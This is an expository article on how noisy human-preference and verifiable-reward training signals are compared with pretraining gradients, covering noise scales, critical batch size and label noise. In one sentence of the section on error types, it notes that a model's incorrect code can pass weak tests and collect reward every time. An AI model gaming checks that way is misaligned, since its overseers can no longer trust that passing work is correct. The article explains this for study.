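# How noisy is learning from human preference signals compared with self-supervised learning

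## Two ways a language model learns, and what a noisy update is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token of existing text, trillions of times. During post-training, it writes its own responses, and developers use judgements of those responses to make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. The judgements may come from people, from a second network that imitates people's choices, or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Both phases change the same parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, and both estimate the direction of each change from a limited sample of data. The estimate therefore contains random error, and the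 larger the error, the more data a useful change needs.

### Gradients, batches and steps

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For next-token prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess produces a high loss. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step lowers the loss by moving each parameter a small distance in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry.

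Ideally the gradient would average over all the data. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, point out that this would mean processing the entire data distribution at every step, which is wasteful if not impossible. Training code instead draws a batch of $B$ examples and averages their gradients:

$$G_{\text{est}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla L_{x_i}$$

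where $L_{x_i}$ is the loss on example $x_i$. This works like an opinion poll. Over many possible batches, $G_{\text{est}}$ averages out to the true gradient, but any single batch misses it by some random amount. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the single-example gradients (how much they scatter around their mean), the batch gradient has covariance $\Sigma/B$. A batch a hundred times larger has a hundredth of the variance, and its typical error is a tenth as large.

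Each step is mostly noise when the batch is very small, although many such steps together still move the model in the right direction. If the batch is very large, a second batch of the same size would give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the computation for little gain. McCandlish and colleagues expect the transition between these two cases to come roughly where the noise in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. The gradient noise scale, which is the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of their mean, estimates the batch size at which this happens.

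The $1/B$ rule assumes that examples are independent. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) warns that, in post-training, a larger batch cannot remove some of the variation if samples are correlated or the learning problem changes during training.

### From next-token prediction to human feedback

Pretraining is self-supervised, which means nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the answer to every prediction. A passage of 4,096 tokens supplies about 4,096 targets. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the first stage of pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model, at 5.93 trillion tokens, compared with 45 billion for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family. With this much data, batches can also be large. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*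 (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the batch grew from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens over about 2 trillion tokens of training.

Predicting text is a different goal from following instructions helpfully, and nobody knows how to write down a loss function for helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead judge which of two outputs is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A network learned to predict a reward from those choices, and the agent then trained on the predicted reward. The agent learned most of the tasks with between fifteen minutes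 and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. This mattered because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person score all of it would cost far too much.

OpenAI applied the same design to language in InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, document in unusual detail. Their pipeline ran in this order:

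1. Labelers wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The data covered about 13,000 prompts. (This is next-token prediction again, on better text.)
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Every ranking breaks down into comparisons, judgements that one response beats another.
3. A reward model learned from the comparisons to give any response a single score. The difference between two scores stands for the log odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other.
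4. The language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, wrote responses to some 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Apart from the written examples in the first stage, human judgement enters this process only through the comparisons. The prompts in the last stage had no human labels. The policy produced 256,000 rollouts from them, about eight per prompt. A rollout is one complete sampled response; for a model that acts as an agent, it also includes the tool calls and their results. Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512 rollouts and split each into eight smaller ones, which gives 500 batches and 4,000 training steps without asking people for any new judgements.

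The policy also generates its own training data, so unlike a pretraining corpus, the data change as the model does. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which each response comes from the latest version of the policy.

Some tasks don't need a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program. If the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, the response gets a fixed reward, and otherwise it gets zero. Unit tests can check code in the same way, and proof checkers can check formal logic. People still have to supply the problems and the checks, but no one compares responses. Developers now often combine verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human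 Feedback* lists DeepSeek R1 as a model whose final training stage mixed the two.

Most measurements of gradient noise in language-model reinforcement learning come from RLVR. One likely reason is limited access to human preference data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. RLVR results can inform the last stage of RLHF, which also updates a policy on sampled rollouts, but they don't measure errors in human comparisons.

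### Three kinds of error under one name

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert also describes preference fine-tuning as using "noisier data" than instruction tuning. "Noisier" could mean at least three things, each with a different remedy.

Sampling noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over all the data. In pretraining, it depends on which passages are in the batch. A policy update has an additional source of sampling noise, because the policy samples its tokens at random and can answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. Using more independent examples, in one batch or over several steps, reduces sampling noise.

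Label noise is random error in the comparisons. It arises when a labeler misreads a response, or when two responses are so close that the choice is effectively random. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every comparison had one right answer and labelers erred independently, that rate would mean each labeler was wrong about one time in six. Christiano and colleagues accounted for such errors in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person's response was random, however much the two clips differed in quality.

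Random errors largely cancel given enough independent comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a direct test in which reward models were trained on partly randomized labels and then evaluated on a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 with a quarter of the labels randomized, and 0.757 with half randomized. It fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random.

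Systematic error in the reward, unlike random error, pushes the same way every time. If labelers tend to pick the longer answer when they are in a hurry, ten times as many hurried labels would give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn shifts of this sort, but bases this on how networks behave in ordinary supervised learning, not on a measured RLHF run. The reward model can also add errors that its labelers did not make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of responses had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models, but −0.12 with those of people.

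Not every consistent error does this kind of damage. In the *Beyond Binary Preferences* experiments, systematic shifts in the labels left accuracy between 0.808 and 0.846, about the same as with clean data. Presumably the damage depends on whether the error changes which response ranks higher.

Agreement rates cannot distinguish these cases. Two labelers who share a bias will agree, so their error never appears as disagreement. Two people can also disagree without either being wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. The one-in-six figure above could therefore be too high or too low.

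Automatic checks avoid human labelers' mistakes, but they can still be systematically wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an incorrect program may pass its tests by exploiting their weaknesses, and the check will then reward it every time.

Sampling noise in a policy update averages out over more rollouts, while label noise averages out only over more comparisons. Once the reward model is frozen, any mistakes it learned from label noise stay the same for every rollout it scores, so they become systematic errors in the policy's training.

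### What to count

Any statement about the amount of noise per example depends on what an example is. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for one small open model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and the unit changes from stage to stage:

| Stage | One batch | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens (about 2.1 million tokens) | The next token of the text |
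| Supervised fine-tuning | 128 sequences | The tokens of the example response |
| Preference training (DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model) | 128 comparisons | Which of two responses was preferred |
| RLVR | 48 prompts with 16 responses each (768 rollouts) | An automatic check of each response |

The pretraining batch contains 512 sequences and the RLVR batch contains 768. However, each token in pretraining has its own target, while a rollout may run to thousands of tokens and earn a single reward. The pretraining batch therefore has thousands of times more targets than the RLVR batch has rewards. A fair comparison of noise has to use the same unit for both.

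Comparisons of gradient noise can mislead when batch sizes are counted in different units. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides, states that the gradient noise scale is orders of magnitude higher in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. The slides compare critical batch sizes "in the thousands" for supervised learning with millions for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. But the Dota figure counts transitions, which are single time steps of play, and many of them come from the same game. Language-model pretraining reaches similar numbers when batches are counted in tokens, which are equally small units. *OpenGNS* (2026) measured noise scales of up to a million tokens for GPT-style models, which would be only about 244 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. Even within reinforcement learning, OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) reports that useful batch sizes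 differed by a factor of more than 10,000 between the simple game Pong and full Dota matches, both with game rewards rather than human preferences. The claim in the slides may well hold per rollout, but these figures can't establish it.

Even with the unit fixed, the count can mislead if the examples are not independent. A labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons, so a batch of 64 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training could hold up to 2,304 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by treating all comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element. Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking average out much less noise than 36 from different prompts.

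Asking how noisy human preference signals are means asking both how many examples a good update needs and how many human judgements a whole training run needs. For the policy, the examples are rollouts, which take computation but no human time. The judgements are comparisons, which people have to make and someone has to pay for (Lambert puts a smaller contract for such data at around $500,000). InstructGPT's developers could have doubled their rollout batches without hiring anyone. A run could in principle need very large batches of rollouts and relatively few human comparisons, or the reverse.

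## The gradient noise scale and the critical batch size

How large a batch is worth using depends on how much a less noisy gradient improves a training step. McCandlish and colleagues calculated this for a single step and tested the result on full training runs in image recognition, language modeling and games. None of those runs used human preferences, but the calculation applies to any loss whose gradient can be estimated from a batch, including a reward model's loss and the loss used to update a policy.

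### What one noisy step can achieve

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $G$ the true gradient of the loss $L$. Moving the parameters a distance set by the step size $\epsilon$ (also called the learning rate) against some direction $V$ changes the loss, to second order, as follows:

$$L(\theta - \epsilon V) \approx L(\theta) - \epsilon\, G^T V + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, V^T H V$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how quickly the slope changes along each direction. The term in $\epsilon$ is the reduction in loss from going downhill. The term in $\epsilon^2$ is the increase in loss from going too far, past the point where the slope turns upward.

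If the true gradient were available, $V = G$ would give a best step size of $\epsilon_{\max} = |G|^2 / (G^T H G)$, and the loss would fall by $\Delta L_{\max} = |G|^4 / (2\,G^T H G)$. A real step uses the gradient of a batch of $B$ examples, which is $G$ plus noise with covariance $\Sigma/B$. The noise leaves the downhill term unchanged on average, because it points uphill as often as downhill. It does increase the overshooting term, because curvature makes a detour costly in either direction:

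$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta - \epsilon G_{\text{est}})] = L(\theta) - \epsilon |G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\left(G^T H G + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ adds up the noise over all directions, with more weight on the steeply curved ones. Choosing the $\epsilon$ that minimizes this expression gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^T H G}$$

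$B_{\text{noise}}$ is the curvature-weighted gradient noise scale. A step with a batch of size $B_{\text{noise}}$ makes half as much progress as a noiseless step. At a tenth of $B_{\text{noise}}$, a step makes one eleventh of the noiseless progress, and doubling the batch nearly doubles that. At ten times $B_{\text{noise}}$, a step makes 91% of the noiseless progress, so doubling the batch adds only about four percentage points.

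Computing $H$ is expensive for a large network. If the curvature were the same in every direction, $H$ would cancel out and leave the simple noise scale:

$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

McCandlish and colleagues call the equal-curvature assumption unrealistic, but they mostly measure $B_{\text{simple}}$ because it takes much less computation. Even without that assumption, $B_{\text{simple}}/B$ is the expected squared error of a batch gradient relative to the squared length of the true gradient.

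### Steps against examples

To match one noiseless step, a run with batch size $B$ needs $1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B$ steps. Each of them uses $B$ examples, which makes $B + B_{\text{noise}}$ examples in total. Adding this up over a run gives a trade-off between the number of steps $S$ and the number of examples $E$:

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{noise}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{noise}}}\right), \qquad E_{\min} = B_{\text{noise}}\, S_{\min}$$

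If the noise scale is 1,000 examples, training with a batch size of 250 takes 5 times the minimum number of steps and 1.25 times the minimum number of examples.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 (11 × minimum) | 11 million (1.1 × minimum) |
| 250 | 50,000 (5 ×) | 12.5 million (1.25 ×) |
| 1,000 | 20,000 (2 ×) | 20 million (2 ×) |
| 4,000 | 12,500 (1.25 ×) | 50 million (5 ×) |
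| 10,000 | 11,000 (1.1 ×) | 110 million (11 ×) |

Training steps have to happen one after another, so the number of steps determines how long training takes, while the number of examples determines how much computation it uses. If the examples are human comparisons and the model sees each only once, training with a very large batch also requires many more comparisons.

The two formulas combine into $(S/S_{\min} - 1)(E/E_{\min} - 1) = 1$, a curve that researchers can fit to real runs without measuring gradients. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the fitted ratio $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. The theory's main prediction is that this ratio roughly equals the noise scale, averaged over the run.

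Papers define the critical batch size differently. Under the 2018 definition, a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of examples. Some later work, including *OpenGNS*, allows only 20% more than the minimum. By the formula for $E$, that happens at a fifth of the noise scale, so two papers can report critical batch sizes that differ fivefold for the same run just because their definitions differ. *OpenGNS* found that the noise scale overestimated the critical batch size of its image classifiers under the 20% definition, and that the gap largely closed under the 2018 definition.

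### Estimating the noise scale during training

Computing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of memory. McCandlish and colleagues instead rely on the fact that noise makes a gradient longer. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|G_B|^2 = |G|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

Measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns. If the squared length is $q_m$ for a small batch of $m$ examples and $q_n$ for a big batch of $n$ examples, the solution is

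$$|G|^2 \approx \frac{n\,q_n - m\,q_m}{n - m}, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{q_m - q_n}{1/m - 1/n}$$

Large training runs already produce the gradient's length for both a small batch and a big one. Each processor computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the length of that gradient is the small-batch length. The processors then average their gradients, and the length of the average is the big-batch length.

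If eight processors each handle 100 examples, the true gradient has a squared length of 1, and the total variance is 1,000, then the expected squared length of the measured gradient is 11 for one processor and 2.25 for the average over all eight. The formulas then give $(1{,}800 - 1{,}100)/700 = 1$ for the true squared length and $8.75/0.00875 = 1{,}000$ for the variance, so the noise scale is $1{,}000/1 = 1{,}000$.

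Measurements from a single step will differ from these expected values, and the estimate of $|G|^2$ is a small difference between two large numbers. If the big-batch figure were 20% too low, the noise scale would appear to be about 2,160, and if it were 20% too high, about 630. Those two ratios average about 1,400, which is 40% too high even though the errors were symmetric. Averaging the two estimates of $|G|^2$ and the two estimates of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ before dividing gives the correct value of 1,000, which is why McCandlish and colleagues keep separate moving averages for the numerator and the denominator. If the big-batch figure were 40% too low, the estimate of $|G|^2$ would be negative and the ratio for that step would be meaningless.

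How much to smooth is a matter of judgement. *OpenGNS* found that short averages were noisy and very long ones were slow to follow real changes. The ratio between the two batch sizes made little difference. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variance by treating every processor's gradient as an independent sample.

### Measurements from handwritten digits to Dota 2

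To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained each model at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They recorded the steps and examples each run needed to reach a series of performance targets, fitted the trade-off curve, and compared the critical batch size with the simple noise scale from a single well-tuned run. The Atari and Dota 2 agents learned from game rewards. The "average" columns show averages over a training run.

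| Task | Unit | Critical batch size, early | Critical batch size, average | Simple noise scale, early | Simple noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | images | 20 | 200 | 50 | 900 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | images | 50 | 500 | 300 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | images | 300 | 900 | 400 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | images | 1,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
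| Autoencoder on SVHN | images | 10 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Variational autoencoder on SVHN | images | 10 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Billion Word language model | tokens | 700 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari, seven games | frames | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | frames | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | frames | not measured | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 100,000 | 24,000,000 |

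The noise scale follows the critical batch size across about six orders of magnitude, even though measuring it adds little computation to one training run, but it is only a rough guide for any single task. On average it was 8 times too high for the SVHN classifier, 20 times too low for both autoencoders, and 10 times too low for one-against-one Dota. McCandlish and colleagues say they cannot explain why the ratio between the two varies. They also measured the curvature-weighted noise scale for the SVHN classifier, trying different step lengths at each batch size, and it was closer to the critical batch size than the simple noise scale was. The five-against-five Dota entry is weaker evidence than the rest because the team could not do the full set of runs and reported the batch size it was already using as a lower bound on the critical batch size.

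The language model was an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on sequences of 20 tokens, so its critical batch of 100,000 tokens was about 5,000 sequences. When McCandlish and colleagues varied the length and number of sequences, both the noise scale and the critical batch size depended mainly on the total number of tokens. That supports counting pretraining batches in tokens, although 20-token sequences are far shorter than modern ones, which contain thousands of tokens.

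Reinforcement learning did not by itself produce a high noise scale in these runs, since all seven Atari games had lower noise scales than the language model, comparing frames with tokens. Dota's noise scale was far higher than Atari's, and the full five-against-five game's was 80 times that of the restricted one-against-one version. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that the full game's greater diversity of situations caused this difference. They also expected sparse rewards and long time horizons to raise the noise scale, because these make it harder to tell which action earned the reward. A single reward at the end of a long response has both properties, but the table includes no language task with such a reward.

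The SVHN results compare a classifier and an autoencoder on the same images. The classifier learned from one label per image, while the autoencoder learned to reproduce the whole image. The classifier's simple noise scale was 2,000 times larger (4,000 images against 2). McCandlish and colleagues had expected it to be larger, because a generative model may get more information from each example. However, the measured critical batch sizes differed by a factor of only about 12, and by 2.5 when the classifier was compared with a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise of its own. Richer targets probably do make an image's gradient less noisy, but the simple noise scale greatly overstated the effect on batch size here.

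### Why the noise scale rises, and how the learning rate affects it

In almost every row, the average is well above the early value. As a model approaches a minimum of the loss, the average gradient $G$ shrinks. The gradients of individual examples still differ, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ shrinks less or not at all, and the ratio grows. OpenAI's explanation is that an image classifier, for example, first learns edges and textures, which appear in most pictures, so a few images are enough to estimate the gradient. Later it learns to tell whole objects apart, and a small batch contains only some of them.

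Model size affects the noise scale mainly through the loss. McCandlish and colleagues trained LSTMs of three sizes and found roughly the same noise scale at equal loss. The larger networks ended with higher noise scales because they reached lower losses.

The 2018 analysis finds that if the noise scale rises during a run, the batch size should grow with the square root of the noise scale, so that saving one more step takes the same number of extra examples throughout training. The predicted benefit is small unless the noise scale changes enormously. For the SVHN classifier it was about 4%, although some actual runs improved by more.

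The noise scale also depends on the learning rate, which makes it easy to misread. McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 partway through training an image classifier and the Billion Word model. In both, the measured noise scale rose about 16-fold, then returned to roughly its earlier level when they restored the settings. They compare the ratio to a temperature. With a high learning rate, the parameters keep moving around well above the minimum of the loss, where $|G|$ is large. With a low learning rate, they settle near the minimum, where $|G|$ is small and the noise scale is therefore high, even though the data have not changed.

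In the ImageNet run, the noise scale was between 2,000 and 100,000 images during the main phase of training, and it rose to hundreds of thousands and even millions after the scheduled cuts in the learning rate. Runs with well-tuned learning rates give consistent noise scales, which *OpenGNS* confirmed for newer architectures at batch sizes that differed by up to a factor of 16. But a fair comparison between pretraining and reinforcement learning needs a well-tuned learning rate in both, because otherwise part of any difference in noise scale may come from the learning rates.

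### Uneven curvature

The simple noise scale equals the curvature-weighted one only if the loss curves equally in every direction. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with a gradient of 1 in each and curvatures of 100 and 1. If the noise variance is 1,000 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one, the simple noise scale is 550 and the curvature-weighted one is about 990. If the two variances are swapped, the simple noise scale is still 550, but the curvature-weighted one drops to about 110. The simple noise scale can therefore be too low or too high, and it is impossible to tell which from its value alone.

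The curvature of real networks is very uneven, and a few steeply curved directions can account for much of the extra loss from a larger batch. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) started from checkpoints of a language model trained with batches of 128,000 tokens and switched to batches of 2 million, which made the loss worse. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 most steeply curved directions out of about 85 million. For most of the run, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss over a short stretch of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%.

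Uneven curvature also makes the progress from a single step hard to predict. McCandlish and colleagues found that the updates in their runs were about twice as long as the step that would have lowered the loss most. According to the second-order formula, a step that long leaves the expected loss unchanged, yet the models were learning. This is probably because the steep directions dominate each update, so the parameters jump back and forth along them while progress in the flatter directions is slow and hard to see in any one step. McCandlish and colleagues concede that the formula for progress per step is inaccurate in such cases. They defend the weaker claim that it gives the right relative speeds at different batch sizes, and most of their fitted curves support this.

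*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if the simple noise scale rises and falls with the curvature-weighted one, nobody knows what factor converts it into a batch size, or whether a fixed factor exists. In the two language models the paper tested, the noise scale was far below the critical batch size. The wide range of ratios in the 2018 table supports this objection. The simple noise scale seems most useful for detecting large differences between tasks or stages of training, and least useful for choosing between, say, 500 and 1,000 rollouts.

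### The noisy quadratic model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, follow a whole run instead of a single step, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is a bowl, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\theta_i^2$, with its own curvature $h_i$ in each direction. Every gradient includes random noise of variance $c_i/B$ in direction $i$. With a fixed learning rate $\alpha$, the expected loss in one direction after $t$ steps is

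$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(t)] = (1-\alpha h_i)^{2t}\,\ell_i(0) + \left(1 - (1-\alpha h_i)^{2t}\right)\frac{\alpha c_i}{2B(2-\alpha h_i)}$$

The contribution of the initial loss $\ell_i(0)$ decays exponentially, leaving a noise floor given by the fraction at the end of the formula. At this floor, the noise in each step raises the loss as much as the step otherwise lowers it. With a higher learning rate, the loss generally reaches the floor sooner, but the floor is also higher.

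With $h_i = c_i = 1$, a batch size of one and a learning rate of 0.1, the floor is about 0.026. One can lower it tenfold by cutting the learning rate to 0.01, which takes about ten times as many steps, or by raising the batch size to 10 at the same learning rate. Both options use about the same number of examples, but the larger batch takes less time. This advantage lasts only until the learning rate reaches the largest value at which the steepest direction does not diverge. Beyond that, a larger batch still lowers the floor, but the floor no longer limits the run. The critical batch size lies at this transition.

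*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) finds a similar limit in an exactly solvable model of one artificial neuron. The largest stable step grows in proportion to the batch size until the batch is about as large as the effective rank of the inputs (roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially), and then stops growing.

The noise floor is also why the learning rate needs retuning at every batch size, as the 2018 derivation assumes. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained language models with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, all at the same learning rate. At first, smaller batches reached a given loss on less data, as the trade-off formula predicts, but later in training the larger batches needed less data. Runs below a certain batch size could not reach the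 target loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute the formula's failure to schedules that keep the learning rate constant for most of training. But a noise floor proportional to $1/B$ would produce both effects whenever the learning rate is the same across batch sizes, so their runs don't show that the formula fails when the rate is tuned for each batch size.

In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of data, network and training algorithm. They concluded that earlier papers disagreed about whether large batches harm a model largely because of differences in tuning and in compute budgets at each batch size.

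### How the optimizer moves the critical batch size

The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each update is the batch gradient times the learning rate. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Researchers can use the noisy quadratic model to see how changing the optimizer affects the critical batch size.

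Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, this is much like multiplying the learning rate by ten, and it raises the noise floor by about the same factor. At small batch sizes, the noise floor already limits the learning rate, so momentum has no advantage over a higher learning rate. At large batch sizes, the noise floor can rise and still stay below the target loss, so momentum speeds up training. Momentum therefore raises the critical batch size.

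Preconditioning rescales the gradient to even out the curvature. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, the steepest of 10,000 directions had 10,000 times the curvature of the flattest. Dividing each direction's gradient by the square root of its curvature reduces that ratio to 100, so the flat directions converge much faster. It also amplifies their noise, so preconditioning helps most when the batch is large, and it raises the critical batch size. Averaging the parameters over recent steps lowers the critical batch size because it directly reduces the noise floor, which is part of what a larger batch would do.

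Zhang and colleagues then tested these predictions on five networks across three image datasets and one language dataset, tuning each optimizer separately at each batch size. K-FAC, an optimizer that estimates curvature explicitly, had the largest critical batch size in every case. Adam generally came next, followed by SGD with momentum, and the differences were clearest in a small transformer trained on text. The critical batch size therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the data, but $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$ has no term for the optimizer.

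The best optimizer also depends on the batch size. Dang and colleagues compared five optimizers on language-model pretraining, retuning each at every batch size. SOAP gave the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens but fell to third place at 2 million, behind Shampoo and one other. They also proved that such a reversal can occur in a noisy quadratic model with only two directions, even with ideal tuning.

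For optimizers that resemble Adam, a different noise scale may fit better. If an optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which is a simplified version of Adam, what matters is how often noise flips a sign. Naganuma and colleagues derive a noise scale for this case,

$$B_{\ell_1} = \left(\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sum_i |G_i|}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of entry $i$ across examples. Suppose a model has 100 parameters with a gradient of 1 in each. If one parameter has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1, the simple noise scale is about 101, but the sign-based one is only about 4, because the noise spoils a single entry and leaves the rest fairly reliable. If the same total variance is spread evenly over all 100 parameters, both noise scales are about 101. With an optimizer of this kind, two sets of gradients can have the same simple noise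 scale and still need very different batch sizes.

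## Noise in next-token prediction

Pretraining is the baseline for judging how noisy preference signals are. It uses no reward and no comparisons that someone could mislabel, but its gradient is still noisy, partly because text is not fully predictable.

### Unpredictable text

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. At one position, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the list of those probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that actually came next. Suppose the same context occurred many times, and token $j$ followed it with true frequency $q_j$. The average gradient would be $p - q$, and the total variance would be $1 - \sum_j q_j^2$. For these scores, the noise scale is therefore

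$$\frac{1 - \sum_j q_j^2}{\sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2}$$

The noise scale is the gradient's variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The variance depends only on the text, while the average gradient shrinks as the model improves. If two continuations are equally likely and the model gives them 60% and 40%, the variance is 0.5, the squared length of the average gradient is 0.02, and the noise scale is 25 tokens. If the model improves to 51% and 49%, the variance is still 0.5 but the noise scale rises to 2,500 tokens, so detecting an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples.

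Once the model is exactly right, the average gradient is zero and only noise remains. *DEEPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives the same remainder, $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, for tokens that a policy samples from its own probabilities. It is about 0.02 where one token has a 99% probability, and 0.9 where ten tokens are equally likely, so most of this noise comes from places where the text could go several ways. (The noise scale of a whole network also depends on how its parameters affect the scores, so the formula explains the mechanism but can't predict a batch size.)

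No model can remove this noise. For text with stable statistics, the lowest achievable loss per token tends toward the entropy rate, as *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) explains. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next token given everything before it. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes a fitted law for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. With rounded figures, it is

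$$L \approx 1.82 + 482\,N^{-0.348} + 2085\,D^{-0.366}$$

The constant estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It makes up about 53% of the predicted loss for a 100-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens, 72% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion, and 92% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion. The exact shares are uncertain. Schaipp's fits to another set of runs put the constant at 1.26 with one formula and at about zero with another, and zero can't be right for real language.

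The remaining noise is also uneven. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) shows that when a model's predictions nearly match the data, the covariance of the gradient noise is approximately proportional to the Hessian. The noise is then largest in the steeply curved directions. The simple noise scale will therefore be lower than the curvature-weighted one unless the average gradient also lies mostly in those directions. This may partly explain why the simple noise scale tends to be too low for language models. *OpenGNS* suggests a related cause, that the curvature is uneven because a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

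### Varied text and correlated tokens

Training on different passages also changes the model in different ways. A page of Python shares little vocabulary with a page of court records, and a small batch may contain only one of them. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, in models with 14 to 70 million parameters, randomly ordered text often had a higher noise scale than text sorted by linguistic measures such as the variety of its verbs, especially late in training. The difference was smaller at 1 billion parameters. However, sorting probably doesn't make a batch more representative of the whole corpus, because the passages in a sorted batch resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the corpus.

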